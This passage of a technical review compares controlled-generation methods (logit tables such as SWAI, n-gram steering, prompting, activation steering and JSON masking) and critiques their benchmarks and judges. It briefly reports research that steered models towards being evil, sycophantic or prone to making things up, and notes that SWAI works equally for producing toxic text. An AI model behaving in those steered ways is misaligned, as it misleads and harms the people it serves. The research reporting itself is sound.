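SWAI adds negligible computation during generation, because it only looks up numbers in a table and adds a constant. If the tokenizer changes, the developer has to count the labelled texts again with the new tokens, which takes far less computation than retraining the two models DExperts uses. SWAI cannot run through OpenAI's logit_bias parameter, because the favoured tokens change at every step.

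### Results on reading level, politeness and toxicity

For reading level, An and colleagues used OneStopEnglish, a collection of news articles each written in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. The model had to paraphrase an article at a given level, and a language model judged the level of the result.

The team shuffled the scores among the tokens to check that the scores themselves mattered, and not just the disturbance to the model's output. Accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points, depending on the level. Using the table for advanced text to steer towards elementary text reduced accuracy at the elementary level from 91.7% to 9.5%. So the table determines the direction of the change, and the judge was not simply labelling everything elementary.

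In a paraphrasing test, a model can copy much of the article and so keep its original level. An and colleagues therefore also ran a test in which the model received only one or two opening sentences and continued freely. Accuracy was 78.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 70.2% for Llama 3.2 1B. The larger model hit the target level in 83.4% of elementary texts, 82.6% of advanced texts and 68.4% of intermediate texts. The lower intermediate score is as expected, since few tokens are distinctive of that level.

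The strength of the bias matters more than the paper suggests. An and colleagues write that it needs no delicate tuning for each task, but lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 cut accuracy on the paraphrasing test from 84.5% to 64.7%. Accuracy also fell at 2.0 and 2.5. Their main result is the best of these four scores, all from the same test, which slightly inflates it, though luck in choosing among four values cannot explain a lead of more than 45 points.

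SWAI also beat the other methods on politeness, which An and colleagues tested by having the model rewrite requests from a collection with human politeness ratings. In this test, shuffling the table lowered the score by 25 to 36 points. But the steered text had worse perplexity than text from prompting alone, so the gain in politeness came with less natural sentences.

The toxicity test gave models credit for writing toxic text when that was the target. With a prompt, the model did so only 0.5% of the time, which gives an F1 of about 0.01, but a developer who wants a harmless chatbot would count this as a success. SWAI produced toxic text more often while precision stayed high. An and colleagues acknowledge that their method works equally well in the harmful direction, and that it makes misuse easier because it requires no training.

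### The baseline and the judge

The prompting baseline was weak because the experiment used base models. The prompt described the model as a writing assistant, banned web addresses, and asked for a paraphrase at the chosen level.

The comparison also gave SWAI more information than the prompt. SWAI had statistics from the whole labelled corpus, while the prompt had no worked examples, which had been very effective for base models in the test by Lin and colleagues. The comparison would have been fairer if the prompt had included one article in all three versions, and the corpus contains many such articles.

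The near-chance scores of GeDi and DExperts are harder to explain. Both methods had steered sentiment reliably for Zhong and colleagues, which suggests that they were poorly suited to this task or its settings. Their earlier successes were on short continuations, whereas the articles here were 650 to 1,000 tokens long.

The judge's instructions favoured SWAI most on politeness. They listed signs of a polite request, including greetings, thanks, apologies, "please", and "could" or "would". Nearly all of these are among the tokens that SWAI favours for politeness, such as "Thanks", "Hi", "sorry" and "Would", so the method adds the same words that the judge is told to look for. A human reader might also find the result polite, but a request can contain all of these words and still be rude.

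For reading level, the judge was told to ignore topic words and look at features such as sentence length, repetition and density of information, which is a better test. But if garbled text made the level hard to judge, the judge had to choose the lower one, so incoherent writing could pass as elementary. One of the paper's examples, an elementary text about the Amazon, says that rainforest "does not exist only in Africa" and then that there are others in other parts of Africa. A ten-year-old could read this easily but would learn something false. The rule cannot account for the good results at the advanced level, where favoring the lower level worked against SWAI.

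The experiment also had more suitable data than is available for most attributes. OneStopEnglish tells the same stories at each reading level, so differences in the word counts mostly reflect the level and not the topic. An and colleagues describe the counting as a modest extra step, which is true only if someone has already written or labelled the texts. They also took the tables and the test material from the same collections, so there was little of the domain shift that affects toxicity classifiers. A table built from Wikipedia editors' requests, where "revert" is a sign of rudeness, might work less well in a hotel's booking chat.

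### Phrase counts from Don Quixote

Counting phrases instead of single tokens might be expected to capture more of a style. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried this in January 2026 and got poor results. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, and Ahmed counted sequences of one, two and three tokens in *Don Quixote*, in 200,000 news headlines and in 200,000 abstracts of scientific papers. The counts give the probability $P_n(v)$ that token $v$ comes next in the corpus after the preceding $n-1$ tokens. The paper gives this rule for changing the logits:

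$$z'_v = z_v + \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{3} w_n \ln P_n(v)$$

The weights $w_n$ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the control strength $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. Ahmed applied the rule to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 20 general prompts.

Only one setting improved the style. With *Don Quixote* and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, perplexity under the n-gram model fell by 24.7%, which indicates a closer match to the book, and perplexity under TinyLlama fell from 43.4 to 21.1. For headlines and abstracts, every strength above zero made the match worse. With headlines, TinyLlama's perplexity exceeded 25,000 at high strengths. Telling the model to write in the style of Cervantes improved the match to the book by 76.7%. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, improved the match to headlines by 93.3%.

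Ahmed blames the short context of n-grams and the mixture of authors in the other two corpora. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. If the program implemented it as printed, it steered the model away from the style. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the rule can never raise a logit. Ahmed applied it only to tokens found in the n-gram tables for the current context, so tokens that never occur in the corpus kept their logits. For example, a token with probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 under the three counts loses 1.2 from its logit at full strength, which cuts its odds against a word that Cervantes never used by about 70%.

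The measurements fit this reading. As the steering strength rose to 0.9, the share of generated tokens that were among the 5,000 most common in the headlines fell from 83% to 45%. The one success, a 24.7% change on the abstracts, may be due to chance, because there were only 20 prompts and the standard deviation of the unsteered scores across them was three times their mean.

The study is therefore weak evidence against phrase counts in general. *Transferring Extreme Subword Style* (Messner and Lippincott, 2025) reports that logit scaling based on n-grams did transfer unusual style at the level of word pieces, such as dialect spellings, while keeping the text fluent. Another difference from Ahmed's method that probably matters is that SWAI compares two groups of texts, so a word that is common everywhere, such as "the", gets no credit for being common in the target texts.

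Repetition lowered perplexity here, as it had in Yang and Klein's test. One text generated at a steering strength of 0.4 repeats sentences about rain on the narrator's skin until it reaches the length limit. It still scored better than the unsteered text on both style (393 against 784) and fluency (1.4 against 1.9).

### Control that fails unnoticed

A classifier can also be fooled, even when its output indicates complete success. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, August 2026) studied this in a system that steers a model's hidden states rather than its logits. The system summarizes a text as a short vector called a concept code. Simple classifiers predict the text's attributes from this code, and the language model learns to write the text from it. To request a new text, the developer needs a code for the wanted attributes, and an obvious way to get one is to adjust the code's numbers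 until the classifiers predict those attributes.

Bing and Shao tested steering with word counts on restaurant reviews, using four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. Separate classifiers then checked the finished reviews for these attributes. Chance accuracy was about 42.5%.

| How the code was found | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted until the classifiers agreed | 43.0% | 41.5% |
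| The same, with a penalty for unusual codes | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Predicted average code of reviews with these labels | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The adjusted codes satisfied the internal classifiers, and the training figures showed no problem. But the codes lay three to seven times as far from those of real reviews as the working codes did, so the language model had never learned to handle them. One output was little more than the words "class" and "kids" repeated. The penalty helped because it kept the codes closer to those of real reviews. SWAI's limit of 100 candidates plausibly has a similar effect at the logits, by keeping the steered text close to what the model would have written without steering.

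The result applies directly only to systems with a concept code. Bing and Shao quote a score of 41.7% for FUDGE, which modifies the logits, from an earlier test on the same kind of reviews. That score is also at chance level, but they did not investigate the cause.

Outside classifiers did not always detect the failure. In a simpler test on positive and negative reviews with Llama 3 8B, one classifier scored the broken texts at 50.0% and another at 91.6%. Bing and Shao say the second classifier tends to label degraded text positive. This cannot fully explain its high score, because it also correctly labelled 83% of the texts that were meant to be negative. The garbled texts probably still contained enough words of praise or complaint for the classifier to identify the intended sentiment, since a method based on word counts supplies such words.

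Perplexity exposed this failure, averaging 432 for the broken texts and 17 for texts written from the code of a real review. It would not have flagged Ahmed's looping narrator. Bing and Shao also had Claude Opus 4.7 read 20 of GPT-2's broken restaurant reviews, and it rated none of them as fluent.

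## Prompts and logit methods tested on the same tasks

SWAI beat prompting by a large margin on base models. Two broader studies that included instruction-tuned models reached opposite rankings. Ashok and Póczos found that a plain instruction beat every logit method they tried. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) found that GeDi steering a small model matched a prompt given to a much larger one on sentiment and beat it easily on topic. Both comparisons have faults that affect the ranking.

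### Ratings by people

Ashok and Póczos ran most of their tests on Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model from 2023. Each method continued the same 50 prompts (20 for the topic task), and three paid raters scored every output from 1 to 10 for the attribute and for fluency. The instruction for avoiding toxicity was "Continue the text Make the output nontoxic", and the team did not try to improve it. A second version of the prompt added two worked examples.

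The main competing methods were FUDGE and NeuroLogic. For each candidate token, NeuroLogic generates the model's most likely continuation and scores the result with a classifier. A simpler method, reranking, generates several complete outputs and keeps the one the classifier scores highest. The table shows the average attribute ratings.

| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
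|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person writing | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |
| Plain prompt | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Prompt with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

The plain prompt beat NeuroLogic by 0.38 points on toxicity and FUDGE by 0.51. The paper reports these ratings with ±0.43, which is an average standard deviation, not a margin of error. If that is the spread between the 50 texts, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.09, and both leads are too large to be due to chance. If it is the spread between the three raters' averages, the standard error is about 0.35, and either lead could be due to chance.

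The better evidence is that the plain prompt beat both steering methods on all five tasks, although its lead over FUDGE on sensational writing was only 0.02. Its text was also slightly more fluent on the toxicity task, scoring 7.66, compared with 7.61 for FUDGE and 7.48 for NeuroLogic. The claim that prompting matches human performance is weaker, because the paper's first author wrote all the human texts.

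On a sixth task, writing an ironic two-sentence story, the plain prompt scored 7.65 and the human 7.91. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours, so the team left both out.

The steering methods might have been able to perform better. To choose their settings, Ashok and Póczos generated five outputs per setting on the sentiment task, and the first author scored them by hand. The classifiers also depended on GPT-3.5's labels. But the prompts weren't tuned at all, so neither approach was optimized much.

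### Scores from classifiers

Lorandi and Belz compared systems whose developers had each tested them with different prompts and evaluators. They selected ten specialised systems from 380 search results and added two prompted models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct. For each of 7,231 openings from four collections, most systems generated three texts per attribute value. Three classifiers labelled every text, and a system's score is the average share of texts that received the requested label.

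| System | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, plain prompt | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, with examples | 82.1% | 51.1% |
| Falcon 40B, plain prompt | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| Falcon 40B, with examples | 65.8% | 39.0% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| DExperts | 50.4% | not tested |

Guessing would score 50% on sentiment and 25% on the four topics. Prior CTG trains vectors that go in front of GPT-2's input, so it isn't a logit method.

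GeDi and the plain Llama prompt are effectively tied on sentiment, and which one scores higher depends on the classifier used. GeDi led by 97.6% to 92.3% with one classifier, while Llama led by 89.3% to 81.0% with another. The second classifier missed 27% of the positive reviews in a test on Yelp data, which probably explains some of GeDi's low score with that classifier.

Adding examples made both prompted models worse, but the examples were poor. The example of positive text was a sentence about tectonic activity and the cooling of the moon's interior. The example of negative text described a test article a quarter the size of a sail that a company planned to fly in 2016. A model that copied their tone would write neutral text.

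The gap on topic is larger and harder to interpret. The topics were World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, the four categories of the labelled news dataset AG News. All three judges and GeDi had learned these categories from AG News. Llama was only asked for a text "with a World topic" and was not told what AG News counts as world news. World and Business were the weakest topics for most systems, but not for GeDi or Prior CTG. When Ashok and Póczos used a plain prompt to ask Mistral to write about "World events", human judges scored the result slightly above the human writer's text. So GeDi's lead of 84.0% against 55.6% partly reflects knowledge of one dataset's labels, though that knowledge would still help a developer who needs exactly those labels.

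The DExperts result almost certainly comes from a mistake in the set-up. Lorandi and Belz list the method's control strength as 0.0, which multiplies the difference between the expert and the anti-expert by zero and leaves plain GPT-2. Since half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative, an unsteered model should score about 50%.

Fluency scores turned out to be just as sensitive to the choice of measure. Falcon's plain-prompt texts had a perplexity of 1,911 on the sentiment task, compared with 99 for GeDi's, which would suggest that Falcon wrote gibberish. Lorandi and Belz also used the syntactic log-odds ratio, which allows for rare words:

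$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $p_M(S)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the text $S$, $p_u(S)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $S$ without any context, and $|S|$ is the length of $S$. Higher scores are better. Falcon scored 12.7 and GeDi 11.5, which reverses their order on the other measure. The two measures agreed almost perfectly on the specialised systems, but hardly at all once the prompted models were included.

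### Exact counts and required words

Ashok and Póczos also set structural tasks that a program could check, such as writing a given number of words or sentences. The table shows how often Mistral Instruct succeeded on the openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Requirement | Reranking | Plain prompt | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | 2% | 78% | 8% |
| Exactly 5 words | 2% | 12% | 3% |
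| Exactly 10 words | 0% | 14% | 9% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 6% | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 78% | 88% | 96% |
| Exactly 1 noun | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No pronouns | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The prompt did well on loose limits and badly on exact word counts, probably in part because of its wording. The template asked for output "between" a lower and an upper limit, so a request for exactly five words apparently read "between 5 and 5 words". NeuroLogic was strongest at writing two or three sentences, where looking ahead shows whether the text is about to stop in the right place. Some of its scores on other prompt sets, such as 12.5%, are impossible with 50 outputs, so it evidently completed fewer than 50.

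The results for word classes look wrong. All three methods scored 0% on the one-noun and two-verb tasks with all five sets of prompts, and between 94% and 100% on the no-pronoun task. Short texts often contain exactly two verbs by chance, so some outputs should have passed. A checker that failed to recognise most nouns, verbs and pronouns would produce the same pattern. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that the model could not count word classes, although it plausibly found this hard, since it also did poorly on exact word counts.

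Lorandi and Belz tested a different hard requirement, that each text include four given words, such as "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield". With a plain prompt, Llama 2 70B used at least one of the words in 89.8% of its texts but all four in only 27.6%. BOLT, which learns a new set of logit biases for each text, used at least one word in 99.0% of its texts but all four in only 26.7%, and took almost five minutes per text. C BART, a model built to insert words into a sentence and revise around them, used all four every time, but its texts scored lower on fluency than Llama's, 9.7 against 13.2.

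### Two attributes at once

Developers often want a text to have several attributes, such as a positive sentiment and a sports topic. Researchers commonly report the average of the two attributes' success rates, which doesn't show how often a text has both. Lorandi and Belz counted a text as correct only if it had the right sentiment and the right topic.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both |
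|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, plain prompt | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, with examples | 77.5% | 48.7% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Falcon 40B, plain prompt | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Prior CTG did better than PPLM here in the paper's own figures, although the text describes PPLM as the best system. PPLM also had an easier task, because its only matching topics were scientific, and every system did best on science.

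The last column is close to the product of the sentiment and topic columns. For Llama's plain prompt, 0.876 × 0.557 gives 48.8%, and the measured figure was 48.4%. Success on one attribute was therefore almost independent of success on the other. If three attributes each succeeded independently 90% of the time, all three would be present in only 73% of texts.

Asking for both attributes at once hardly affected Llama's success on each. By the same majority vote of the classifiers, Llama had scored 89.1% on sentiment alone and 56.0% on topic alone with a plain prompt. Prior CTG's topic score fell much more, from 82.7% to 64.9%. A prompt can name both attributes, but Prior CTG has to find one vector that works for both.

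Multi CTG's scores are at chance level for the two sentiments, the four topics and their eight combinations. As with DExperts, the cause seems more likely to be a faulty set-up than an ineffective method.

### Original and repeated scores

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their own results with those in the original papers on the same prompts.

| System and attribute | Original | Repeated |
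|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |

The correlation between the columns is only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published scores may substantially misrepresent what systems can do. These figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because the low correlation depends heavily on DExperts. The other seven pairs have a correlation of about 0.74. CAT-PAW's topic score may also have risen simply because it too was given only scientific topics in the new test.

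Changing the classifier shifted GeDi's sentiment score by more than 16 points, and BOLT's score fell 15 points when other researchers ran it with different judges. A lead of two or three points in a paper that uses a single classifier therefore means very little. The DExperts case also shows that comparisons can easily go wrong when researchers run other people's code without checking that the steering is on.

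### Why the two studies disagree

Ashok and Póczos compared methods on the same model, at least for Mistral Instruct. Lorandi and Belz compared complete systems, using GeDi to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and prompting a Llama model with 70 billion. Because the models differed, their result does not show that adding GeDi to Llama would work better than prompting Llama. It does suggest that a small steered model can do a narrow job well with much less memory. GeDi needed about 9 gigabytes and Llama about 138, though GeDi took 2.8 seconds per text and Llama 1.9.

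The only steering method in both studies is DExperts, which was apparently switched off in the second. Ashok and Póczos did not test GeDi, and Lorandi and Belz did not test FUDGE.

The tasks and judges also favoured different methods. Developers train chat models to be harmless and pleasant, so avoiding toxicity and writing positively are close to what Mistral Instruct does anyway. Lorandi and Belz asked for negative texts as often as positive ones. Their classifiers only had to recognise an attribute, so a method that pushes hard towards typical words of praise or complaint will pass. People who rate a text from 1 to 10 can score a crude version lower.

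The first study is more relevant to a developer who already has an instruction-tuned model, and its results support trying an instruction before training a classifier. The second study provides reasonable support for steering when the categories are fixed, labelled data exist and the model has to be small.

All the prompted models in these two studies date from 2023, and most of the specialised systems that Lorandi and Belz tested are built on the even older GPT-2. Instruction following has improved a great deal since then, so prompting a current model would probably work better than these studies suggest on exact counts and required words, and perhaps on topics too.

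Some recent work combines prompting with logit manipulation. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) contrasts the logits produced under two system prompts to push the output away from the default assistant's style. A control strength sets how far the output moves.

### Activation steering as a third method

Most newer comparisons set prompts against activation steering, which edits the hidden states. Early versions, which An and colleagues review, took the difference between a model's hidden states under two opposing prompts, and later ones averaged such differences over many examples. The usual edit is

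$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

where $w$ is a vector associated with the attribute and $\alpha$ is the control strength. Because the edit comes before the final layers, its effect on each logit depends on the context, unlike that of a fixed bias.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated instructions. Each of the 500 concepts had 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote that half for less than a cent per set.

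A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The overall score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, so an answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" fluently but ignores the question gets a 0.

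Averaged over both models and two layers of each, prompting scored 0.894. The best activation method, ReFT-r1, which learns its vector by training, scored 0.543. Taking the difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labels, to break hidden states down into thousands of features. Turning up the feature that seemed to match the concept scored 0.165. Stronger steering made every activation method worse at following the instruction.

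The prompt's score improved most with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger, while ReFT-r1 scored slightly lower on the larger model. This supports the view that the 2023 comparisons understate what prompting can do now.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the features had poor labels. They matched features to user tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the control strength for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to the LoRA score from the original benchmark but trailed prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. They also found that the AI judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that fully matched the requested concept. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful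 for research than for products.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) examined how prompts change hidden states in ways that ordinary activation steering does not. They took answers written under a prompt such as "be sycophantic" and ran the same answers through the model without that instruction. The difference between the two sets of hidden states gives the prompt's effect at each token. This effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

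Their replacement lets the strength vary with the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \max(0,\; u \cdot h + b) \cdot w$$

The vectors $u$ and $w$ and the number $b$ come from training. The method makes no edit at tokens where $u \cdot h + b$ is negative. In the most successful version, Heyman and Vandeputte applied such an edit at every layer and trained all the edits together to reproduce the hidden states that the prompt produces. They could leave out training examples in which the prompt had failed, so the edits could in principle outperform the prompt.

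On AxBench it did. The table compares it with earlier scores at layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Imitation of a prompt, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The lead on the larger model is small. On the smaller one, the answers contained the concept more reliably but were noticeably less relevant to the question. The imitation was also trained on 72 answers per concept written by a stronger model, an advantage the prompt lacked. A fairer comparison would have included a few of those answers in the prompt as examples.

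Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. When its outputs were as coherent as those from prompting, the imitation expressed these traits more strongly than prompting did on all three models, though the difference was under two points on the two Llama models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the imitation scored 83.9 out of 100 and prompting scored 71.6.

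Format instructions, such as writing in a given number of sections, were harder. The table shows how often four models followed them. For these versions, Heyman and Vandeputte trained the edits to make the correct answers likely because copying the hidden states worked less well.

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
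| Steering at all layers | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Prompt and steering at one layer | 89.8% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 93.1% |

A single steering vector for "use several sections" cannot specify whether the user wants two or three, which a prompt can do in one word. Combining a prompt with steering worked best, presumably because the prompt supplied the details and steering made the model follow them more closely. However, the combination lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

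Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use the comparison with prompts to argue that steering need not continue throughout the answer. Their theory concerns attention, the step in which a model gathers information from earlier tokens. One attention head computes a weighted average,

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the information from token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. Suppose the last token of the input has weight 1 and information $v$, and an added prompt token would have weight 3 and information $v_p$. Changing the last token's weight to 4 and its information to $(v + 3v_p)/4$ leads to exactly the same sums as adding the prompt token. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, a single steering vector can make this change. The match is exact for one head and a limited set of later tokens, and it becomes less accurate elsewhere, so it doesn't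 prove that steering can replace a prompt in a whole model.

Experiments on four models and five tasks tested steering only a short stretch of tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt and sometimes covering just that one. This often kept much of the control that steering every token gives and did less damage to the model's general abilities. The trade-off between control and general abilities was competitive with prompting, and better in some settings. Steering at the start could still influence the format of the final answer after the model had finished reasoning.

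Customers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra cannot use any of these activation methods, because they cannot edit the hidden states.

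## Forcing valid JSON by masking tokens

Masking is the main form of logit manipulation that customers of the leading closed models can still use. They supply a JSON schema and get output that fits it. Developers want this because one missing bracket can make a reply useless to the program that receives it.

### From a schema to a mask

Suppose a calendar program needs the length of a meeting, and its schema requires one field, `duration_minutes`, containing a whole number. The masking program first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules describing every permitted text. It then uses the grammar to work out which tokens may come next at each point. The first token must open a curly bracket, the next ones must spell the field name, and after the colon the model must write a number.

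The model computes its logits as usual. The program then gives every illegal token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

$$P_{\text{mask}}(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(v \mid x_{<t})}{\alpha_t} \quad \text{for every legal token } v$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the total probability the model assigned to the legal tokens. Suppose that after the colon the model assigns 45% to "30", 10% to "60" and 45% to a quotation mark, which would turn the number into text. The quotation mark is illegal, so $\alpha_t$ is 0.55, and the probabilities of "30" and "60" rise to 82% and 18%. The program draws a token, updates its position in the grammar and repeats until the JSON is complete.

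Masking requires no labelled texts, because the schema supplies the rule. It can also be fast. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested two masking programs on five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed four of the models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and slowed four of them by 9% to 13%. With either program, all 14 of each model's outputs fitted the schema, compared with 11 to 14 without a mask.

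Masking guarantees valid JSON only if the model finishes its output. The mask blocks illegal tokens, but the model can still reach the length limit while a bracket is open. This is probably why only 91% to 98% of masked outputs were valid on a set of competition mathematics problems in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026).

### How masking distorts the choice

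A mask blocks tokens that can't lead to a valid output, but it doesn't account for how likely the remaining tokens are to lead to one. Suppose an output can start with token a (probability 0.6) or token b (0.4), and the model would go on to produce a valid ending 10% of the time after a and 90% of the time after b. Without a mask, 6% of all outputs are valid and start with a, and 36% are valid and start with b. So b should start about 86% of the valid outputs (0.36/0.42).

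With masking, the program draws b only 40% of the time. The mask leaves the probabilities of a and b unchanged because each can lead to a valid output. If the program draws a, the mask then forces one of the rare valid endings.

| Output | No mask | Ideal choice among valid outputs | Step-by-step mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a, valid | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| Starts with b, valid | 36% | 86% | 40% |
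| Invalid | 58% | 0% | 0% |

Reddy and colleagues give the general formula. Masking divides the original probability of a valid output $y$ by the product of all the $\alpha_t$ along the way:

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

In the example, this product is 0.1 for outputs starting with a and 0.9 for those starting with b. Masking therefore gives the largest boost to outputs that the model was unlikely to finish in the required form. If the model already writes JSON reliably, every $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the mask changes little.

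A program could sample from the ideal distribution by generating freely and discarding every invalid output. That would take 2.4 attempts on average here, but it is impractical if only one output in a million is valid. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that sampling exactly from the ideal distribution is intractable, so practical methods only approximate it.

FUDGE used Bayes' rule for a similar problem, multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the finished text would have an attribute. If the attribute is validity, this gives the ideal distribution. A mask replaces that chance with 1 whenever it is above zero. Deng and colleagues instead estimate the chance with a hidden Markov model trained on more than a million of the language model's answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.2% with this method and 81.3% with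 an ordinary mask that enforced a sentence giving the final answer. Some of the gain may come from the simpler prompt, since Deng and colleagues also leave the format out of it.

### The dispute over reasoning

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary text with formats requested in the prompt and with JSON mode, a setting offered by model providers. They reported that stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, including GSM8K, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as they change places. JSON mode often helped with classification, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses.

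A good mask would remove the causes of some of the losses. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. A schema with a fixed field order prevents this. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but the team's parser failed to parse roughly 60% of its JSON answers, which probably explains most of the drop.

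In November 2024, Will Kurt of .txt, the company behind Outlines, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not comparable. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. When Kurt reran the last-letter task on Llama 3 8B with a better JSON prompt, accuracy was 77% with a mask and 73% without one. He also found small gains on the other two tasks. The company has an interest in this result, and the difference on the last-letter task is only six of 150 questions, so the reruns are weak evidence that masking improves accuracy, though they are good evidence against a large loss.

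Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed Kurt's conclusion for Llama 3 8B but found a different pattern on GPT-4o mini. On the object-tracking task, GPT-4o mini scored 95.1% in plain text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Castillo used a separate prompt for each format, so these drops reflect the combined effect of requesting JSON and enforcing it.

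Lee and colleagues measured the effects of the format request and the mask separately on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Across mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, requesting a format in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. The request changes the model's input, as the layout changes in FormatSpread did, so it can affect the answer before the mask removes any tokens. Most structured answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

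Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that such models only seem unaffected because the tests are too easy for them. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, when it had to produce structured output.

### When a mask cannot hurt

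In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let $x$ be the prompt, $R$ the reasoning that the model has already written and $y^*$ the correct answer. The proof assumes that the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format are the same with and without the mask, and that the rule permits $y^*$. Then

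$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t \alpha^*_t} \ge P(y^* \mid x, R)$$

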